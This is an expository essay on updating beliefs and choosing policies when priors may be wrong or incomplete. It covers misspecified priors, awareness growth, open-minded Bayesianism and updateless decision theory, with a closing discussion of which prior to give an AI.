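The pilot would do best by responding correctly to E. But a pilot with hypoxia who *plans* to respond correctly will end up with a credence of 0.9 or 0.1 at random, and would do better by planning to return to 0.5. In earlier work, Schoenfield distinguished the procedure that is best to follow from the one that is best to plan to follow. This distinction explains why both verdicts are attractive.

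The 2025 paper asks whether the pilot could reach 0.5 by conditioning. People can do this with evidence about their eyesight. Someone who has credence 0.5 that a wall is red becomes more confident when it looks red, then returns to 0.5 on learning that their colour vision is no better than chance. This works because their prior treated their eyes as an instrument whose readings are evidence only if they are more accurate than chance. The pilot could likewise treat reasoning as an instrument that reports whether E supports "enough fuel".

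Schoenfield argues that this can't work if the reports are about what it is rational to believe. For hypoxia to return the pilot to 0.5, the pilot must start with credence 0.5 that E supports "enough fuel". If the alternatives are 0.9 and 0.1, the rational credence given E alone is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so E supports neither conclusion. A pilot who works this out should be almost certain that E does not support "enough fuel", and so can't treat a report that it does as informative.

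Schoenfield sketches a solution in which the pilot has one set of credences for immediate answers and another for the answers that careful thought would produce. The pilot's immediate credence in E starts at 0.5, and they revise it by treating their careful judgement as an expert's. When the pilot learns of the hypoxia, they stop trusting that judgement, and their immediate credence returns to 0.5 by conditioning. The careful credences also change, though not by conditioning, because the pilot can no longer reach the conclusion that clear thought would have produced. On this account, the pilot is uncertain about what careful thought would conclude and whether to trust it, but not about what rationality requires.

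This helps the pilot, who has reason to distrust a particular stretch of reasoning and can fall back on the opinion that came before it, but not someone who doubts every standard they could use to check a belief. Demski reports Yudkowsky's view that justification has to stop somewhere, so finding bias in the process that produced a prior isn't enough to make one give it up. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, suggests that any well-motivated principle for abandoning beliefs in such cases would also support scepticism about everything. If a belief can't be recovered from what Schoenfield calls a perspective of doubt, reasoning aimed at the truth can't settle whether to keep it. Dai's AI faces this problem with coin A. If it sets aside the 0.6 because a coin toss produced it, it has no opinion left from which to derive 0.5 or any other number.

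## When the prior leaves out the truth

An agent's prior can have an unobjectionable origin and still give the truth zero probability, in which case conditioning will never correct it. *Reflective Bayesianism* gives an example with a coin. The coin is fair, but the agent starts with credence 0.5 that the chance of heads is 1/3 and credence 0.5 that it is 2/3.

Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the odds on 2/3 are

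2ʰ⁻ᵗ : 1.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Ten more heads than tails bring the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis, and ten more tails than heads bring them to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the second. As the tosses continue, the difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero but strays further and further in between, so the agent's beliefs never settle. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that the agent considers one of the two false hypotheses at least 1,024 times as probable as the other.

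Leaving out the truth doesn't always have this effect. If the chance of heads were 0.6, the agent would become confident that it was 2/3, and its predictions would stay slightly wrong. Berk proved in 1966 that conditioning leads to whichever of the agent's hypotheses is closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives long runs of data the highest probability. When the coin is fair, the agent's two hypotheses are equally close to the truth.

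### Why the agent sees nothing to fix

An agent in this position could do better by underreacting to the tosses, as Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. Their agent moves only part of the way towards the credence that conditioning would give:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × result of conditioning.

If γ shrinks at a suitable rate (for example, 1/n at the nth toss), the agent's predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses. Here that is an equal mixture, which gives heads the correct probability of 1/2. Underreacting can also do harm. In another of their examples, a signal has a 2/3 chance of being high in the true state, but the agent thinks the chance is 9/10 in that state and 1/10 in the only other state. Conditioning would make the agent certain of the true state, while underreacting leaves its credence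 in that state at 17/24.

*Reflective Bayesianism* suggests that the agent with the coin would be better off settling on even odds, or better still adding "fair" to its hypotheses, and that a Bayesian can prefer such changes. But neither is an improvement when judged by the agent's own prior p. Settling on even odds means underreacting to the evidence, which departs from conditioning, so the agent expects to lose by it. The agent also expects to lose by adding "fair". Suppose a proposed prior q gives 1/3 to each of the three hypotheses. After one head, an agent that started with p has credence 5/9 in a second head, and one that started with q has 29/54. Judged by p, acting on 29/54 in the insurance example would add (1/54)²/2, or about 0.0002, to the expected loss. No expected gain offsets this tiny loss, because p gives no weight to the coin being fair, the one case in which q would help.

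An agent that still wants to add the hypothesis "fair" to its prior p must be relying on an opinion that p leaves out, such as a suspicion that most coins are fair.

### Checking a model against the data

Suppose the first 200 tosses include exactly 100 heads. The agent's odds are back to even, so the agent has learned nothing about the coin from conditioning. Yet this result has a probability of about 0.056 if the coin is fair and only about four in ten million under the agent's prior. An agent that had initially assigned "fair" a credence of 0.001 would now assign it 0.992.

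Many statisticians would notice the misfit and change the model. In *Can You change your Bayesian prior?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether a Bayesian may do this, and the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Stephen Senn respond in the discussion below the essay.

Gelman treats a statistical model as a placeholder. If the conclusions from fitting it don't make sense, the analyst must have information that the model omits, and should improve the model and start again. Gelman sees no reason to single out the prior for revision, since the analyst can also change the assumptions about how the data arise.

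Senn considers changing the prior illegitimate because a prior is like data the analyst already has, and no statistical procedure lets people change their data. Senn argues that if any result could make you want a different prior, your prior was wrong even for the results that would have left you content with it. When a placeholder prior passes its check, the analyst proceeds as if no result could have led them to replace it, which makes the conclusion too strong.

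The coin illustrates Senn's point. After seven heads in ten tosses, an agent with the two-hypothesis prior has a credence of 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1) that the chance of heads is 2/3. It might see no misfit and keep that credence. But if it had been ready to consider "fair" all along and had given each of the three hypotheses a prior probability of 1/3, its credence in 2/3 would be only 0.66.

Mayo worries that a prior chosen after seeing the data can't represent information separate from the data. Frequentist statisticians have to adjust their error rates if they let the data suggest a hypothesis, but Bayesians traditionally have not had to make such an adjustment. David Cox warned that analysts could make even very surprising effects seem plausible after the fact. I. J. Good recommended imagining every possible result in advance and choosing a prior one could accept whatever happened, though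 he allowed that people might still have to change it.

Gelman and Senn can agree about the mathematics. Conditioning takes the model as given, so replacing the model is a revision unless the analyst's opinions already included the alternative. The opinions of the physicist who noticed the digits of π probably did. Senn is right that, in that case, the written prior misstated the analyst's opinions. But nobody can write down all their opinions in advance, so Gelman's procedure seems reasonable if the analyst remembers that a model which passed its check could have failed it.

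An agent that plans to replace its model is exposed to the bookmaker's trick, but Weinstein (2010) shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that the guaranteed losses are small if replacements are rare. If the agent in the urn example had changed its prior only after an event with probability 0.01, rather than after a red ball, the same fall in the ticket's price would have earned the bookmaker 0.0033 instead of 0.165.

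### Replacing a prior after a surprise

Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010) gives a formal rule for this kind of replacement. The agent has several candidate priors, a weight for each, and a threshold. It acts on the candidate with the greatest weight. If it learns something whose probability under that prior was above the threshold, it conditions as usual. Otherwise it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the news under that candidate, adopts the candidate that now has the greatest weight, and conditions that one on the news.

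Ortoleva has in mind an investor who lives through a financial crisis. Suppose the investor gives a weight of 0.9 to a model in which a crash has a 1% chance each year, and 0.1 to a model in which the chance is 20%. The threshold is 0.05. When a crash happens, the investor rejects the first model, because it gave the crash a probability of only 0.01. The new weights are proportional to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the investor adopts the second model. A standard Bayesian would instead average the two models from the start. Here are the two investors' credences in a crash during the coming year:

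| | before the crash | after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| acts on one model at a time | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| averages the models | 0.029 | 0.141 |

The investor who averages the models responds to the crash by conditioning and never has to revise a prior. If the first investor's weights represent real opinions, that investor should also prefer to average. Under those weights, acting on 0.20 instead of 0.141 after the crash adds about 0.0017 to the expected loss in the insurance example.

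Ortoleva accepts that a standard Bayesian would average, and gives four reasons why an agent might not. First, working out the predictions of many models takes a lot of work, and people may dislike being reminded how little they know. Second, people tend to neglect improbable possibilities. Third, they may prefer simple theories for their own sake. Fourth, an agent that considers complex theories may fit them too closely to past data and predict worse. The work of calculation and the danger of overfitting could justify using one model at a time, while the other two reasons mainly explain why people do it.

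The rule follows from a condition Ortoleva calls Dynamic Coherence, which replaces dynamic consistency and rules out circular reactions to news. Suppose learning A would make an agent sure of B, learning B would make it sure of C, and learning C would make it sure of A. The agent must then have the same preferences after learning any of the three. If it also satisfies dynamic consistency, its threshold can be zero. It then conditions whenever it can, but unlike the jumper who was certain of success, it also has a rule for events to which it gave zero probability.

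A positive threshold makes the agent's reaction depend on how finely it describes the news. For the agent with the coin, any exact sequence of ten tosses has a probability below 0.009, so with a threshold of 0.01 it would reject its prior whatever the sequence was. If it learned only that there were seven heads, which it had given a probability of 0.14, it would keep its prior. And if "fair" isn't among its candidates, the agent won't arrive at it however surprising the tosses are.

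### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The agent with the coin could have described the hypothesis it left out, but sometimes an agent hasn't conceived of the truth at all. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had never considered general relativity. Their credences in the theories they knew already added up to 1. If they had kept those credences when the new theory appeared, they would have had to give it a credence of 0, and conditioning could never have raised it above 0. When an agent comes to conceive of a new possibility, philosophers call it awareness growth.

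In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, known as reverse Bayesianism. When the agent makes room for a new possibility, it keeps the ratios between its credences in the old ones. Suppose a doctor gives credence 0.6 to flu and 0.4 to a cold, then hears of a new virus and gives it 0.2. The doctor divides the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so flu gets 0.48 and a cold gets 0.32. If a test later rules out the new virus, conditioning on that result returns the credences to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new virus should get.

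It also matters which ratios the agent keeps. In an example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, you are staying at Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You have credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob, who is a tenant, so you also have credence 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant. If you keep the ratios between all three credences, "Bob" and "a tenant" remain equally probable, which leaves no credence for the other tenant.

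We could avoid this by applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities, which here are Bob and the landlord. Pettigrew gives a counterexample to that version too in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022). You have no information about your friend Jan's politics, so you have credence 1/3 that she is a liberal, 1/3 that she is a centrist and 1/3 that she is a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. It seems reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. But this raises your credence that Jan is a liberal to 1/2, twice your credence that she is a conservative.

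The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson describe a case in which a new possibility changes how old evidence bears on the others. You see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. Suppose your odds on an affair rather than friendship were 1 to 9 before the visit, and you thought the visit 45 times as likely if they were having an affair as if they were just friends. The visit then raised your odds to 5 to 1. Once you have thought of the party, you might consider the visit only 9 times as likely if they are having an affair, which makes the odds even. If you kept the odds at 5 to 1, you would be relying on a judgement that you made only because you hadn't thought of the party.

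Romanovskiy accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but keeps it as part of a more general procedure because it makes the smallest change that a new possibility requires. Reverse Bayesianism seems a sensible default for the doctor if the new virus has no bearing on whether flu or a cold better explains the symptoms.

### Conflicting rules from the arguments for conditioning

Pettigrew applies six standard arguments for conditioning to awareness growth and finds that they support three different rules.

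The arguments that compare plans by expected value don't constrain the agent, because it can't calculate the value of a plan for responding to new ideas. It would need to know which idea it would have in each state of the world, and its prior doesn't cover this. It also can't plan for a specific new idea without already having the idea.

Betting and accuracy arguments that assess a prior and a plan together require the prior to be a weighted average of the credences the agent might end up with. This requirement is weak, because for any change you make, some imaginary change in the other direction would balance it. Suppose you have credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left. You may lower it to 5/12 when you think of the difference between socialists and communists, provided you would have raised it to 7/12 if you had thought of a similar distinction on the right.

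The remaining arguments use the old prior to evaluate the new credences directly. Under these arguments, an agent that has only divided an old possibility more finely must keep its old credences, so you would have to keep your credence that Jan is a liberal at 1/3. If the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as when you realise that Jan might be a leftist, the arguments don't constrain the new credences, because the old prior no longer covers every possibility and so can't be used to calculate an expected value.

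Pettigrew concludes that a prior has authority for an agent only as long as the agent sees the world through it. A new idea often ends that authority, typically because the agent realises it would have started with different credences if it had thought of the idea earlier. The effect is usually limited to related credences. For example, an agent who realises that Jan might be a leftist has no reason to reconsider its credences about how many white rhinos there are.

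Keeping the old credences can also lose you money. If you have credence 1/3 in each of the three original positions, you will pay £1 for a bet that pays £3 if Jan is a liberal, and £1 each for the same bet on her being a centrist and on her being a conservative. You break even if she is any of these and lose £3 if she is a leftist. You therefore risk a loss with no chance of a gain, though you can see this only after you have thought of leftists.

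Pettigrew's view also lets agents abandon a prior without any new idea or evidence. One objection is that someone whose credence in rain goes from 0.3 to 0.5 would have been more accurate overall, whether or not it rains, with 0.4 at both times. Pettigrew replies that by the time the agent chooses the second credence, it is too late to have started with 0.4. This answers the objection but leaves the agent without a rule for when to abandon a prior, and Pettigrew thinks there isn't one.

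### Letting new hypotheses in

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesian that can add statistical hypotheses as people think of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether such an agent is sure to learn the truth once someone has proposed it. An ordinary Bayesian with the true hypothesis in its prior will, with probability 1, end up making the right predictions. The open-minded agent has the same guarantee if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but may not if they keep coming.

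In one version, the agent can give a new hypothesis any credence between 0 and 1, and it scales down the others in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.9 and the agent has already added the hypothesis that says so. If it keeps adding hypotheses that predict tails on the next toss, and gives each a credence of 0.2, its credence in tails will rise above 0.2 each time, so its predictions will never settle at the true chance of 0.1.

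A second version limits the damage by reserving a fixed amount of prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Each new hypothesis takes its prior from this reserve, and the agent then works out what its credence would be if the hypothesis had been there from the start. This still fails, because people can tailor hypotheses to past data. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 40 times, and someone proposes that it was bound to land exactly as it did and now has a 90% chance of landing heads. The agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. But the past tosses have probability 1 under this hypothesis and 2⁻⁴⁰ under "fair", so the agent considers it at least 1,024 times as probable as the truth. Giving later hypotheses smaller priors doesn't help if the agent has seen enough further tosses by the time they are proposed.

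Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by having the agent ignore how well a new hypothesis fits the old data. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had given the past tosses the same probability as the agent did, so the agent's initial credence in the hypothesis equals the prior it was given from the reserve. They prove that once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's predictions of the next toss converge to the true chance with probability 1. It is an open question whether the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

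This repair gives a new hypothesis no credit for past successes. If the agent with 100 heads in 200 tosses adds "fair" with a prior of 0.001, its credence in "fair" is 0.001 instead of the 0.992 it would be if those tosses counted. It would take another 200 tosses with 100 heads to reach 0.992. The repair seems too strict for a hypothesis as natural as "fair", which nobody would suspect of being tailored to the data, but a rule that gave credit for past successes would need some way to tell natural hypotheses from tailored ones.

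### Reserving probability for "none of the above"

The agent with the coin can calculate the expected value of adding "fair" to its prior, because the prior gives that hypothesis a definite credence of zero. The result is a small expected loss, so the prior gives it a reason not to make the change. An agent that has never conceived of a possibility can't do this calculation. Its prior doesn't define an expected value for making room for that possibility, so it provides no reason for or against doing so.

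A catch-all hypothesis only partly changes this. Suppose the agent with the coin reserves 0.01 for "none of the above". To condition on the tosses, it has to decide how probable they are if neither of its hypotheses is true. If it considers all sequences equally probable, 100 heads in 200 tosses will raise its credence in the catch-all from 0.01 to above 0.999. But the catch-all then makes the same predictions as "fair", so the agent has added "fair" under another name. If it leaves these probabilities unspecified, it can't work out how strongly the tosses support the catch-all. Romanovskiy argues against giving a catch-all either a definite prior or definite predictions, and finds that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail.

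An agent with some credence in "none of the above" can still prefer to look for new hypotheses. If it also has an opinion about how good a statistician is at finding them, it can prefer to adopt whatever the statistician proposes, just as the agent in the umbrella example preferred to adopt Bob's credence before knowing what it was. The credence in "none of the above" can also limit how much prior probability a new hypothesis receives. Within that limit, the old prior doesn't determine how much to give any particular hypothesis, because the agent had no opinion about it until someone proposed it.

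## Agents that judge every choice by their original prior

The agents discussed so far condition on what they observe, then use their new credences to choose. An updateless agent instead finds the policy with the highest expected value under its original prior, and does what that policy prescribes for its situation. Wei Dai proposed this rule in 2009 under the name updateless decision theory.

For most decisions, including the one about the umbrella, the two ways of choosing agree, because no plan has higher expected utility under the original prior than conditioning on what the agent observes. But Brown's proof of this assumes that what the agent does after one observation does not affect what would have happened after another.

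### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which this assumption fails. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. After tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. After heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

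| | heads | tails | expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that conditions on tails gives heads a credence of zero, so it expects paying only to lose it $100 and refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays because paying is the better policy according to the prior it had before the toss.

Before the toss, an agent that conditions on the result would agree that paying is the better policy, and would want to bind itself to it, for example with a contract that costs it $1,000 if it refuses Omega. In Nesov's story it can't do this, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Like the causal agent in Newcomb's problem, it would prefer beforehand to be an agent that decides differently.

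The updateless agent has no need of contracts, but it depends on its original prior for good. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the original credence in heads is above 1/101. Whether later evidence about the coin can change the agent's choice depends on how Omega predicts, as Demski and colleagues show with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose every bias is equally probable at the start, the stakes are $10 and $100, and Omega first shows the agent ten tosses, all of which land tails. The agent considers a policy of refusing after ten tails and paying otherwise:

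- If Omega looks only at what the agent would do after those same ten tosses, refusing saves an expected $0.83 and forgoes $0.76. The agent refuses, as if it had conditioned on the ten tosses.
- If Omega pays with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay, counting every sequence it might have seen, refusing still saves $0.83 but forgoes $4.55. The agent pays, as if it had seen nothing.

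An updateless agent acts as if it had conditioned on an observation when its choice after that observation does not affect what happens after other observations.

### Worlds that never go away

If an updateless agent's original prior gives weight to an odd possibility, the agent may keep acting on it after learning that it isn't actual. In the discussion below Nesov's post, a commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent doesn't condition on which of them appeared, so No-mega still matters to its choice after Omega appears, though another commenter thought otherwise.

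Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) bases a general argument on a similar case. Suppose the agent's original prior gave a 50% chance that it would find itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value conditioning for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to choose as a conditioning agent would. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses Omega, no matter how certain it has become that it is on Earth.

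Theorists who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that its prior contains the coin toss and nothing that interferes. A real agent needs a broad prior because it has to learn what problem it faces, and a broad prior will contain many worlds like the lizards'. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably fail to learn, in the sense that imaginary creatures will keep influencing what it does.

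In Demski's other example, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 based on the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent that can afford it keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. Demski expects that some readers who would pay once will feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, because the other outcome would then have been mathematically impossible.

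Dai replied below the essay that paying every week seemed fine. Dai also didn't see why Lizard World should be a special problem for updateless agents, since an agent that conditions might start with a high credence in a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat apples. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, which would solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

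Demski answered that updateless agents have the lizard problem as well as the apple problem, and that the lizard problem is harder. An agent that conditions can rule out Lizard World by looking around, but nothing it sees on Earth is evidence against the God who dislikes apples, so conditioning can't help there. A low prior probability for Lizard World protects an updateless agent only if something limits the rewards. At a probability of one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion to change its decision about Omega.

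Another participant pointed out that for every world that rewards a behavior, there may be another that punishes it. Demski conceded having overstated the case, but didn't expect the rewards and punishments to cancel out completely. Demski also came to think that the weekly coin example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

### Letting the prior catch up

Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the credences it would reach by conditioning P₀ on its observations over time.

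- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's choices are those of an updateless agent whose original prior was Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning*: at time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t) would, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

If f(t) equals t, the second condition describes an agent that conditions at once. Demski means an agent that updates more slowly. Suppose the agent always uses the credences that conditioning would have given it ten weeks earlier. If Omega keeps returning about the same coin toss, the agent pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because it never uses the latest result in time to refuse. Once it has known for ten weeks that it is on Earth, the lizards no longer affect its choices.

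Learning-UDT has the agent judge every choice by its original prior, but restricts what that prior may contain. No agent can satisfy it in the weekly coin case, because paying forever is best according to P₀, while refusing forever is best according to the credences updated on the result. An agent could satisfy it only if its prior made such endless dependence between outcomes negligible. Demski leaves open whether any such prior would still be broad enough to learn from.

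An imaginary critic in the essay objects to both conditions. The critic says that an agent that eventually conditions on its evidence has a reason to bind itself beforehand, and that an agent whose prior rules out endless muggings is deluded if they can happen. The critic adds that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its actual situation only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that the reason is good only if the agent's prior is good. In a textbook problem, we stipulate that the coin is fair and that the prior matches it, but an agent in the world has no such guarantee.

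Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, argued in the same discussion that no general solution exists. Others may exploit what an agent learns by updating, but an agent that never updates is stuck with its prior forever, and the formalism gives it no way to determine in advance which updates are safe. Demski suggested paying Omega some of the time, to get part of the benefit without losing too much after tails. Soto answered that the agent must still either pay or refuse each time Omega asks. That is true, but it isn't an objection to the ten-week delay, which is meant to limit how much the agent can lose through an error in its prior.

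### A bargain between heads and tails

Scott Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent might treat the possible outcomes as parties to a bargain. In Demski's sketch, the agent starts with $500 and Omega asks for $100 five times, always about the same coin toss. In Nash bargaining, the parties maximize the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Demski sets that no-deal amount at $0, so the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails.

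| payments | wealth after heads | wealth after tails | product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. If it valued money linearly and had a credence of 0.5 in heads, it would pay all five times, since each payment would add $4,950 to its expected wealth. No credence in heads makes paying exactly twice the uniquely best choice for an agent that values money linearly. Such an agent should pay every time if its credence is above 1/101 and never if it is below 1/101, and it is indifferent at exactly 1/101.

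The fallback of $0 matters a great deal. Without a deal, the agent would keep its $500 after either result. Compared with that, the tails side can only lose from a deal, so it has no reason to bargain. Demski acknowledges this and imagines the payments as part of a larger agreement that also benefits the tails side. A worked-out version might justify mostly ignoring Lizard World as too greedy, but nobody has yet explained what the larger agreement would be.

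### Chicken with an opponent nobody thought of

The agent's prior included both Omega's coin and the lizards. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. They worry that advanced AI systems might commit to policies too early, because in some conflicts whoever commits first wins.

The example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he can predict perfectly how she will respond to each move, and he picks the one that is best for him. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. Once he has dared, she does better to swerve. But if her policy is to swerve when he dares, he foresees it and dares, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare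 whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0, so an updateless Alice always dares.

Now suppose some opponents dare regardless of what they predict. Let c be the probability, under Alice's original prior, that her opponent is one of them.

| Alice's policy | ordinary opponent | opponent who always dares | expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

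Daring is the better policy if c is below 1/10. At c = 0.05, it is worth −0.5. Alice then dares even after seeing her opponent dare, although she can infer that he is one of the opponents who always dare and that she is about to crash.

Suppose instead that Alice has never conceived of such opponents. She plans always to dare, and the possibility occurs to her only after her opponent has dared. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores it and carries out her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she replaces her original prior with the one she now thinks she should have started with, then follows the policy that is best under this new prior, among those that fit what she has already done. She has revised her prior rather than conditioned it, because c is the credence she should have had before anyone moved. The difficulties of setting a credence for a new hypothesis apply here too. Macé and colleagues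 mention a principle of indifference, which would give c = 1/2, and the more realistic option of estimating c from the processes that produce opponents.

If her revised c is above 1/10, Alice swerves, and an ordinary opponent can exploit this. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of the other kind of opponent and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

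By her revised prior, swerving is still best. At c = 0.2 its expected value is −1, compared with −2 for always daring. Open-mindedness lowers her payoff by 1 in the 80% of cases where the opponent is ordinary and raises it by 9 in the other 20%, for an expected net gain of 1. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. That agent would dare, and they reject it because it gives up expected value just to avoid being exploited.

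A critic who had written about races to commit objected in the discussion that the race would continue in a new form, because opponents could now threaten Alice in ways she hadn't imagined to make her revise her prior and give in. The reply was that she does no worse than if she had known of every kind of opponent from the start, since she would have chosen to swerve then too. This seems right as long as Alice sets c by considerations that her opponent doesn't control. If a startling enough threat could by itself push c above 1/10, her opponent would in effect be choosing her prior.

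### Whether updateless agents endorse themselves

An updateless agent has no need to bind itself against Omega. It may also never want to change itself at all, because it already follows the policy that its original prior rates best, and by that prior any alternative is at most equally good. In 2024 Demski called this conclusion only a conjecture and doubted it for agents with broad, and therefore rather ignorant, priors.

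Since then, Demski and colleagues have proved versions of it. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, in a world where only outward behaviour matters. They find this version unsatisfying because no real agent could work out in advance what to do in every situation. Dai's first formulation of the theory is more realistic in this respect, because the agent considers one observation at a time and picks the act with the highest expected value under the original prior.

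An agent of this second kind can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one. After the first choice, someone erases its memory of that choice and tells it that it is now making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it pressed green the first time is g, pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g). If g is below 1/3, it presses red, and it would gain by turning itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

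Demski and colleagues prove that even this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has no such coordination problems. They also assume that it can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes this assumption so that the agent's errors only have to average out to zero as it learns.

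Agents with limited computing power have other reasons to change. *Reflective Bayesianism* points out that an agent that can't predict its own later choices may prefer to commit to a merely decent one. Macé and colleagues add that an open-minded agent might become closed-minded to save computation, to avoid acquiring beliefs it now rejects, or because opponents find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take it more seriously.

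In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden raises a different difficulty, that choices made at different times can be evidence about different things. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each build a machine, and each machine then decides whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that never pays or an updateless one that uses her prior. She thinks Bob has a 50% chance of building an updateless machine, and she thinks two updateless machines would almost certainly act alike. But she doesn't think her choice of machine is evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine will do.

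An updateless machine would pay, because its paying is evidence that Bob's machine, if also updateless, pays too. That makes paying worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Alice calculates that building a machine that pays will cost her $1 whatever Bob's machine does, so she builds one that never pays. The two calculations use the same prior but differ because the machine's decision, unlike Alice's, is correlated with that of Bob's machine.

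Alice is an evidential decision theorist choosing a successor, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an updateless agent deciding whether to let its later self choose freely. A critic extended the argument this way in the discussion of Demski's essay. The critic expected a person's decision about how to program an AI to correlate mainly with other people's decisions, and the AI's decision a thousand years later, once it had become a superintelligence, to correlate mainly with those of other superintelligences.

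Demski replied that a proof would have to assume that a choice has the same correlations as an earlier act that forces the same choice. Demski called this a big assumption but expected any such proof to need something like it, because otherwise the environment treats agents that behave the same way differently depending on how they reach that behaviour. The published proofs do make such an assumption, so they are compatible with Finnveden's example. The claim that updateless agents endorse themselves therefore holds only where the timing of the agent's decision makes no difference.

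### Which prior to give an AI

Demski's essay ends with a thought experiment in which we know exactly what people value and how to make an AI that chooses updatelessly, and only its prior is left to decide. One candidate is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate. With this prior, the AI would sacrifice things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, such as the lizards'. But if its prior contained too much knowledge, it would miss bargains that people would want it to make. For example, an AI built with the knowledge that Omega's coin landed tails would never pay.

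The imaginary critic concludes that people should give the AI exactly their own prior. But people don't know what their prior is. The AI could study them and work it out, much as Christiano wanted an AI to treat its first prior as provisional. Suppose that people have narrowed their prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, that only the AI can discover which is right, and that acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of P₁. If P₁ is their prior, they will want the AI to drop P₂ once it finds this out, so on this question it should update.

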